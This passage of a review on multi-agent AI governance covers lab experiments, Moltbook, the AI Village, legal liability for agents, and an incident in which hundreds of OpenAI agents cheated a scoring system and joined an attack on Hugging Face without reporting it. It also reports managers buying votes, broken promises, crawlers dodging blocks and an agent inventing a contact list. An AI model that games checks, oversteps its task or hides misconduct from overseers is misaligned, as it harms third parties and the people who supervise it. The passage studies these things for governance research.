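The result may be weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The program looked for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers measured collusion the same way, so firms could have learned to stay just below the program's limits or to collude in a form that neither would detect. The firms under the rulebook also received a notice every round about their status and possible penalties, so some of the improvement may have come from frequent reminders.

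*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that sanctions also have to be legitimate, proportionate and reversible. The rulebook's small first steps and its credits address proportionality and reversibility. None of the experiments tested whether agents comply more readily with rules they helped to make, as people often do.

### Giving one agent authority

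A group can also put one of its own members in charge. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, added a manager to a public goods game for five agents. Each agent had 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed returned 0.32 tokens to each member. The manager saw what everyone had contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token it spent took three tokens from the agent being punished or gave three to the agent being rewarded. An agent earns 13.6 more tokens by contributing nothing than by contributing everything, so the manager could cancel the gains of two free-riders in a round.

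Groups of Grok 3 agents cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% with one. The researchers attribute the difference to enforcement, but in that comparison only the agents with a manager could talk to one another. In a separate test, communication alone raised cooperation among Grok agents from 4.5% to 95%. Similarly, groups of Qwen agents cooperated 56% to 76% of the time with a manager, and 62% with full communication and no manager.

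Mixed-model groups provide a fairer test because they could talk both with and without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, but by only 0.5 points in the one that did not. A manager seems to help most when some members would otherwise free-ride and talking is not enough to stop them.

These figures are rough. Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition five times and counted an agent as cooperating if it contributed anything. Gemini agents without communication or a manager cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another.

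Elections did little to improve management. Groups in which every agent ran the same model never replaced a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48. The sitting manager's opponents split their votes among several challengers, and the manager won. Permanent managers produced more cooperation than elected ones, whereas farmers in Uganda contributed more when they had chosen their own monitor.

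The agents in that game competed for tokens, but a team that shares a single goal can also need somebody in charge. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so even perfect software would have to treat 27 of them to meet the first target, which would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,445. The agents therefore couldn't meet both targets and had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

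A single agent usually favoured safety, but a team of one project manager and eight programmers favoured it much less. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team built it than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

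The programmers tended to stay within their own parts of the job. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, and less likely to fix it when they found that it missed sick patients. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to repair it, the estimated gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

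Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. When every programmer was responsible, each could still leave the problem to someone else, much as players in a public goods game leave punishment to others.

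A safety lead in a single firm's team is more like a supervisor than a court, because every agent has the same principal. In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, each agent served a different user. They found that a single agent serving everyone used a shared computing budget much better than separate agents did. A shared agent also did better in three other settings, though the gap varied. When programmers' agents competed to get their code into a release, separate agents running Claude Opus 5 achieved 81% of the best possible value, and a shared agent achieved 92%. When agents arranged group meals and trips, a shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

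Users who don't trust one another may be unwilling to share an agent, so the researchers also tried adding a lead agent while letting each user keep their own. In the computing example, a lead improved results in groups of every size, even when it could only give advice. A lead told to rank jobs by their value did better than a shared agent in groups of four and eight. An advisory lead resembles a court without police, because it can decide whose job comes first but relies on the other agents to comply. They often complied even though this could leave their own users' jobs unfinished, but a user could presumably instruct an agent not to comply.

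Giving one agent authority was less useful when the agents lacked information. Giving the release agents the priority order worked about as well as giving them a lead. In reruns of failed group bookings with Opus 5, 47% succeeded when only a lead could check out, barely more than the 45% that succeeded with no change. The bookings had usually failed because an agent checked out before reading the others' messages. When the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read them, 73% succeeded.

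In a simulated clinic, each urgent patient's agent had to find a same-day appointment and rebook whoever it displaced. Written instructions alone raised the success rate with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%. The agents were told not to settle for alternatives, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Unlike the firms that divided a market, these agents had nothing to gain by ignoring the instructions, since following them helped their own patients.

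### Payments, names and honest enforcers

In most of these experiments, the software deducted fines and contract payments from agents' scores, so agents could not avoid paying, hide profits or go bankrupt. Sajja and colleagues' caterers, which could break their promises, show how important this enforcement is. A real platform would need deposits, or a principal with money that a court could seize.

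The agents also kept one identity throughout. Under EscRepVote, an agent with two false reports has a reputation of 1/6, but it would be back at 2/3 if it could register under a new name. Extra names could also weaken the rulebook against market division. The program measures concentration by summing the squares of firms' shares of a product. A firm with the whole market scores 1, but if it sold half its output under a second name, it would appear to score 0.5, low enough to count as recovery. The separate check for specialisation might still catch it. In CoopEval's votes, an operator with many copies could choose which contract reached the group, but could not make other agents sign it.

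Most of the enforcers had no interests of their own. The program that fined colluding firms could not take a bribe, and the model that checked reports gained nothing by ruling either way. The main exception was the managers in Seyedin and colleagues' study, who were ordinary agents trying to earn tokens. When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen agents privately offered deals, such as a reward in return for a vote. When it paid five tokens a round, agents running five of the six models offered them. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace. Claude agents made many of these offers, yet the groups they managed were among the highest earning, so the offers did not always mean bad management.

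Secrecy also made some agents less honest. When everyone could see whom the manager had punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents never broke a promise about how much they would contribute. When punished agents no longer learned who had punished them or why, these models broke 2% to 4% of their promises. Qwen agents broke about 21% of their promises in both conditions.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's theory, paying an enforcer keeps it honest because members can stop paying if it shirks. The agents in Seyedin and colleagues' experiment could vote out a bad manager but almost never did, so the salary gave them a reason to seek the job but little reason to do it well.

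## What deployed AI agents have been observed to do

In an experiment, researchers know which model controls each agent, what instructions it has and what every other agent did. On the open internet, they often can't tell whether an account belongs to an agent or a person. But they can observe tens of thousands of agents with different owners, on platforms whose rules people bypass and rewrite.

### Complaints on Moltbook

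Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. Like Reddit, it has communities for different topics, and agents can upvote or downvote posts and comments. Agents typically join through OpenClaw, the software in which Ruan looked for governance functions. After an owner installs Moltbook's instructions, their agent regularly downloads a checklist from the site and works through it.

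In February, agents flooded the site with posts claiming tokens in a home-made cryptocurrency called mbc-20. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, counted 356,389 of these posts on 9 February alone, 96% of that day's total. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, they found 886 posts that discussed the flood. Of these, 305 complained about it, including some in communities it had not reached. Feng and colleagues describe this as agents enforcing their norms.

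Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found no evidence of enforcement in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments on Moltbook. The comments received 1,084 downvotes in total over 40 days, whereas downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit. The ten accounts that posted the most material labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious by an automated classifier received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

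The two findings are compatible, because complaints about spam do not harm the spammer. Gossip restrained most ranchers in Shasta County because they heard about it and cared. More than 91% of Moltbook's authors never commented in their own threads, so many may never have seen a reply, and a script that claims tokens has no reputation to lose. Agents were also slow to object to risky posts. Posts containing instructions can be dangerous for software that acts on what it reads, but *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that most comments on such posts were neutral, and that endorsements outnumbered attempts to enforce a norm.

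Feng and colleagues also found recognisable patterns of posting in 130 of the 189 communities they examined. These may be conventions, or just the output of similar models with similar instructions. The method also counted streams of mbc-20 posts as a pattern, so it detected regularity whether or not anyone approved of it.

### When the operator changed the rules

Moltbook's operator had more influence than its members. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to compare activity before and after each change.

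| Date in 2026 | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on new agents' first day | 32.9 actions per new agent | 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | 24,055 such posts a day | 4,167 |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following | 8.3% of posts flagged as spam | 15.6% |
| About 1 March | "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |
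| About 1 March | An instruction to upvote whatever the agent enjoys | 4.4% of comments upvoted | 4.8% |

The figures reported by Zerhoudi and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that hard constraints work and soft guidance doesn't. Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means other posts fell by about 79%. The share later dropped to 15.1%, then rose to 53.1% after the changes of 25 February. New agents averaged 3.6 posts on their first day, despite a limit of three.

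Total posting fell most after an instruction that agents could have ignored appeared in the checklist they carried out step by step. Earlier advice to upvote good posts had been in a reference document. Where an instruction appears may therefore matter as much as whether software enforces it. But moving the upvoting advice into the checklist barely changed how often agents upvoted comments, at least in the four days of data that followed.

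### Who was posting

Humans produced some of this behaviour. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found the site's database unsecured and about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million claimed agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent.

Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those prompted by people. Software that activates an agent every few hours produces evenly spaced posts, while people prompt agents at irregular times. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human involvement, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six widely reported episodes, such as the founding of a religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

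But scripts can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues found uneven timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-running accounts, including one that acted 58,995 times with a typical gap of 0.012 seconds, faster than any person can type. Li's other evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours. This shows which owners were paying attention, but it doesn't establish who wrote the posts.

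Owners influence what their agents post, even when the agents post unaided. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some people bypassed Moltbook's checks to run large spam campaigns. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent called eudaemon_0, which posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them within five seconds of the previous one. The account was probably automated, yet Moltbook briefly suspended it for failing a test meant to prove that it was an AI.

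Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to Moltbook agents. All but eight were linked to just one agent each, and the researchers inferred that each agent had a different human owner. But the typical X account had no followers, and 98.8% still used the default picture, so one person could have opened dozens of them.

### Habits in the AI Village

In the AI Village, agents from several companies often work on a common goal, such as raising money for charity. AI Digest, a research project that follows what AI systems can do, gives the agents their own computers and memory files, plus a group chat. The Village is small enough for people to read what every agent writes. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the organisers want to see behaviour that standard tests miss. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside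 observer, describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how errors spread between agents and how agents leave notes for their future selves.

One such error began when an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. According to the organisers' account, quoted in Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, the other agents agreed that the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. This happened because the group had no habit of asking to see the list, not because any agent was trying to deceive or free-ride.

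Copying could also help. In a contest to win as many computer games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and those that switched to the same games scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers reran the contest without the group chat, agents stuck with the first game they tried.

Newcomers may also pick up a group's bad habits. In the last few days of the 2026 fundraiser, the organisers added an agent running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* reports that it spammed message boards for agents and then waited, as others in the group had done. The agent might have behaved this way in any group, and AI Digest warns that the village is not a controlled experiment.

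Agents can also mistake a breakdown for a deliberate act. On day 433, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 stopped in the middle of publishing a long series of numbered fragments. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* recounts that the other agents decided the silence was deliberate and treated it as part of the work. In a market, if a supplier went silent, its partners would have to determine whether it had crashed or taken the money before punishing it.

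The village's agents have one organiser. A case closer to agents with different principals comes from June 2026, when the organisers of a month-long gathering of several hundred people in northern California offered participants personal agents. The Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* concludes that agents aligned with their own users did not produce an aligned group. The institute helped to run the project, so this is the organisers' own assessment. The conclusion agrees with the simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, in which separate agents used shared resources worse than one agent serving everybody.

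### Norms on an unauthorised message board

The agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also worked for one company, but on separate tasks. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents ran one unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

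Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat the scoring system. Once they found the board, they developed customs for working together. An agent could post HOLD to keep others away from a shared resource, name an owner for a piece of work, or VETO a proposal.

Some agents followed these customs carefully. When a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case. It announced a countdown, heard no veto and replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. Others were careless. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a riskier plan. In another case, an agent complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

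Agents also gave up chances to finish their own tasks. Some volunteered for tests that could end their run, so that others could learn from the result. Coordinators sent recruiters to find agents with little time left, and the recruiters sometimes pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. The agents cooperated far more than would be expected from self-interested agents, since an agent that had finished could not benefit from what the others learned. One OpenAI researcher said the agents' training had sometimes included collaborating with other agents, which may explain this cooperation.

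Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scoring system, and 21 mentioned helping others or returning favours. Concern for the group was therefore not the main reason agents joined. An AI system produced these counts, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

About 700 of the board's 1,200 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 active at its height. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another avoided the most disruptive actions but kept taking part.

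The board's customs protected an outsider at least once. One agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But no agent reported the attack to a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered reporting misconduct, and none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and a few instead raised concerns on the board with the agents whose conduct was the problem.

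The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, although some of the agents involved ran the same model. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable or made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say this left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

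The agents cooperated without a court, a contract or fines, and their attack harmed Hugging Face. The attack would have been more effective if the agents had been better at keeping promises to one another.

### Thirty years of asking crawlers politely

Websites have had a norm for automated visitors since 1994, when the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt. In this text file, a site's owner lists which parts of the site each crawler (a program that collects web pages) should avoid. The file cannot block crawlers, and the official standard, published in 2022, states that the rules are not a form of access control.

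Search engines had good reason to comply, because they needed continued access to sites, and sites wanted the visitors they sent. A company that collects pages to train a model may need each page only once and send no visitors back, which weakens the repeated exchange behind the norm.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how bots responded to increasingly strict robots.txt files. Under a complete ban, a compliant bot would fetch only robots.txt, so compliance with the ban was measured as the share of a bot's requests that went to that file. A bot that fetched the file once and then nine pages would score 0.1. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, and was lower for complete bans than for requests to slow down. Crawlers used for search-engine marketing complied most, closely followed by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, although individual bots varied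 widely.

AI crawlers comply with robots.txt more often than their reputation suggests, but bots that hide their identity make compliance hard to measure. Scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers aren't counted, and those that use a well-known crawler's name make that crawler look less compliant. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some violations to such impersonation, and another that found that major AI crawlers generally complied. TollBit, which sells crawlers access to websites and so benefits from concern about scraping, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier.

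Site owners first responded by making more requests of crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews research showing that the sites behind widely used training data rapidly added restrictions in 2023 and 2024, and that they restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than other developers'. A small but growing number of sites invited AI crawlers. The web company Cloudflare also introduced a line that owners can add to robots.txt to give separate preferences for search, use in AI answers and AI training. The line makes owners' requests clearer, but a crawler that ignores robots.txt can ignore it too.

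Others turned to barriers. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a system that charges crawlers for each page. A crawler that has not agreed to pay receives a price instead of the page. Some sites use Anubis, a free program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing problem first. The work is barely noticeable for one visitor, but a scraper collecting a million pages has to repeat it many times. These barriers are a form of regimentation and can also keep out people, archives and researchers.

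### Names and wallets for agents

Charging a crawler requires identifying it. The agents on OpenAI's message board also had trouble identifying one another within five days, when one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some began signing messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys and signed 429 of the board's roughly 63,000 messages. A signature shows that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who holds it. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

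ERC-8004, a standard for recording AI agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain, went live in January 2026. Its three registries give each agent a lasting identifier, collect feedback from its clients, and record checks of its work. According to the standard, an operator could create fake agents to praise one another. A registry of this kind cannot show whether many agents have the same owner.

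Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced the payment system x402 in May 2025 so that software can pay for a web page or service by sending digital currency along with its request. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, attaches a signed record of what the user authorised, which a seller or bank can check if the user later disputes a purchase. Both systems make it easier to establish who promised what, but they can't determine whether the goods were satisfactory.

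There is little evidence that agents use these systems for ordinary trade. Much of an early surge in x402 payments in October 2025 came from people buying a speculative token. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) see promise in cryptocurrency's low fees and in accounts that need no human owner, but write that it is still little used for payments. They say its supporters have so far mainly shown that such payments are feasible, and ask them to measure its benefits for agents over centralised systems. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses on Moltbook and confirmed past transactions for 3,529 of them (28%). Those records can't show whether an agent or its owner made the payments.

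### Markets that nobody planned

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that a large agent economy may arise by accident. They classify such economies by whether someone designed them and by how easily money and financial problems can pass between them and the human economy. A designed "sandbox" could let agents trade behind a barrier that keeps a crash from spreading to the human economy. By default, however, they expect an unplanned economy with few barriers. The mbc-20 craze showed on a small scale how quickly agents can fill a site with financial activity that its operator then struggles to remove. Human speculators also joined in around Moltbook, and Li mentions a token that rose by 1,800% on excitement about machine sentience.

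Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the experiments in which agents agreed on a letter, worries that a few large platforms may each govern their own agents with too much control, and with nobody to settle disputes between them. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* describes a choice between such private rules and open protocols that would let an agent carry its identity from one platform to another. It treats the legal dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity as an early test. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also warns of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can address. Open protocols would help agents recognise one another across platforms, but somebody would still have to settle their disputes.

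In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get round site owners' blocks. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken other companies' traffic for Perplexity's, and that an assistant fetching a page at a user's request is not a crawler. They disagreed about the facts and about what counts as a violation, and they had no common body to rule on either question. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking it.

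## Legal arguments for governing AI agents through people and firms

A court can settle a dispute like the one between Cloudflare and Perplexity if somebody sues, but it can order only people and organisations to pay. AI agents are not legal persons, as The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* points out, so they cannot owe duties or bear liability in their own name. Courts therefore have to connect an agent's act to a person or organisation, which is fairly easy when one person's agent buys from one shop but gets harder as instructions become vaguer and more agents take part.

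### A mistaken order for paper cups

Suppose Ana asks her shopping agent to buy 1,000 paper cups for a wedding. A shop sells them in boxes of 50 for $6 a box, so she needs 20 boxes, which cost $120. Her agent orders 1,000 boxes by mistake, the shop's sales agent accepts, and Ana gets a bill for $6,000. Nobody on either side checked the order before it went through.

In most of the United States, the two agents have probably made a contract. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under West Virginia's version, published by its legislature as *Automated transaction*, software acting for two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what it was doing or reviewed the terms. Hoffman, in the newsletter profhoffman, describes this as an attribution rule,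 meaning that the law treats the agent's actions as those of the person who deployed it. It doesn't matter whether software can intend anything, because under the statute's official comment the intention comes from how people program and use the machine.

TinyFish recounts that a 1999 memorandum to the drafters proposed a more lenient rule, with similar attribution but defences for malfunction, hijacking, lack of authority and "unpredictable operation". The statute contains no such list of defences. But its comments anticipated software that learns and acts autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

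Ana might still be able to cancel the deal under the statute's rule on errors. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that individuals may cancel a deal if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, even one of their own. But the drafters wrote this rule for a person who makes a mistake while using somebody else's software, such as typing an extra zero on a site with no confirmation page. Ana made no such mistake, and her agent may have clicked through a confirmation page. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses whether any purchase by such an agent is final before the user has had time to review it, and how much time would be reasonable. Courts have barely begun to consider these questions.

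She also has an argument under ordinary contract law. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law, a party may cancel a contract because of its own serious mistake about a basic assumption, provided it did not bear the risk of that mistake. Enforcement must also be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A human salesperson would probably wonder why a private customer wanted 50,000 cups. Only the shop's agent saw this order, so a court would have to decide what the shop had reason to know.

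Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known and believed, found no intention to exploit a mistake, and ruled against Quoine. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* notes that Quoine had wanted to attribute the program's own knowledge to its user. The programmer's state of mind is a reasonable substitute when a program follows fixed rules, but it is less useful for a language model, whose developer never considered an order for 50,000 cups. A log in which the sales agent had written that the order looked wrong might be better evidence.

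If neither argument succeeds, Ana owes the price or compensation for refusing the goods. Suppose she keeps 20 boxes and the shop resells the other 980 for $5 each. She would owe $120 for the boxes she kept, plus the $980 the shop lost on the resale and its expenses. A human assistant who had ignored her instructions might have to reimburse her, but with software she would have to claim against the supplier, whose terms may exclude or cap its liability.

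The shop would be in much the same position if its own agent had made the mistake. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Gilbert + Tobin recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so Air Canada had to compensate the passenger.

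### When the instruction is "make money"

Ana's instruction was precise enough that we can tell her agent got it wrong. Hadfield and Koh quote a much broader instruction, to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. An agent could pursue that goal by borrowing, hiring other agents or buying up concert tickets, none of which its principal has approved or forbidden.

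When the agent is human, such cases depend on whether the agent had authority under agency law. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants. It has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct lead outsiders to reasonably believe that it may act. American agency law generally treats software as a tool, not an agent, so courts can apply these tests only by analogy. The analogy is weak when the instruction is very general. It is hard to establish what a language model reasonably believed, and outsiders rarely see its instructions. Customers know roughly what an estate agent may do because of trade custom, but general-purpose AI agents have no such customs.

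Someone other than the user may also be giving the agent instructions. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for "shadow principals", others such as the developer who influence what a user's agent does. Ana's agent might have chosen the shop because the shop pays the developer to show it prominently. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that charging sellers for a listing, or favouring the developer's own goods, may violate antitrust or consumer protection law. Lee would adapt agency law to these conflicts while keeping its basic structure.

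Desai (2026) starts from software engineering and argues that the client-server design of modern software already addresses several worries about AI agents, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. A payment server that refuses any purchase above $200 would have stopped Ana's order, whatever her agent believed. This regimentation suits limits that somebody can state in advance, but it would do little to constrain an agent with a $100,000 budget and no instructions about how to spend it.

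### Harm that nobody foresaw

Contract law covers people who made a deal, or whose agents made one for them. Other people who are harmed usually sue for negligence, which requires that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. A developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did.

That reply may be weaker than it sounds. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite a line of cases in which the defendant had to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In published incidents, agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. Blycha and colleagues conclude that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. But the victim still has to show that somebody was careless, and may get no compensation if the developer tested the agent thoroughly and the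 user supervised it sensibly.

Under product liability, a claimant must show that the product was defective but need not prove carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive covers injuries and damage to property but not purely financial losses, so it would not help Ana. Legislators could go further and make whoever deploys an agent pay for any harm it causes, even if the agent is not defective. Blycha and colleagues warn that such strict liability would discourage firms from using agents unless the firms can manage and insure this risk.

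Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". They are not automatically liable, and can still argue, for instance, that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

The July break-in at Hugging Face has become an early test of whether firms can be held liable for what their agents do. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September under California's computer crime law. That law applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access to a computer system or causes somebody else to. The new statute prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but the nonprofit still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to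 Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". On 16 November, the State of California filed its own case, which Blycha and colleagues describe as a test of whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

### Who visited Amazon's website?

OpenAI both built and ran the agents. Usually one company builds an agent and someone else uses it, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide whether the builder or the user was acting.

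Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions about where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic so that Amazon could block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a trial court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off the site while the case continued.

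The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. Amazon had relied mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". On their reasoning, the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. The court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's acts under other laws.

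Amazon asked the court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reports that Amazon argued site owners would lose the power to set terms for agents. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the trial court.

Amazon can still bring other claims, such as breach of contract, trespass or unfair competition. Ropes & Gray points to the data company hiQ, which persuaded the same appeals court that collecting public LinkedIn pages was probably not hacking. A trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

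The ruling leaves users more exposed. If users are the ones visiting Amazon, they may also be breaking its terms of service, which the court said Amazon remains free to enforce. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, adds that a developer who does enough to help its users might at some undefined point become the responsible party. If an assistant contacted Amazon from Perplexity's own servers, Perplexity might already be responsible. Developers therefore have a reason to route an agent's actions through the user's device, whether or not the user is better placed to control those actions.

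### Duties on those who build and use agents

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think courts can allocate responsibility without deciding what goes on inside an AI system. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that software has no intentions, so the law should judge its behaviour by objective standards such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies that design and use it responsible for meeting them. A firm shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with a program. TinyFish notes that in contract law, this view means a principal cannot escape a deal by saying it didn't know what its agent did.

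In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt is less confident that the tools used on human agents will work on AI agents. Employers pay bonuses, check work and dismiss people, but an AI agent may act too fast for anyone to supervise and for reasons that nobody can interpret. Kolt wants developers and users to make agents' activities visible to outsiders, and wants liability rules that reflect who could have prevented a harm. Ana could have set a spending limit, the developer could have made the agent check unusual quantities, and the shop could have asked for confirmation. For very large orders, asking a human to confirm is probably the easiest of these precautions, so a sensible rule might place part of the loss on the shop.

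### Identity documents and registers

Making a person legally responsible for an AI agent's harm does little for a victim who can't find that person. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the term "thin identity" for a link between each AI action and a human principal. They compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers' identities. They also think the law will need "thick identity", which would distinguish lasting AI agents from one another and let the law sanction them directly.

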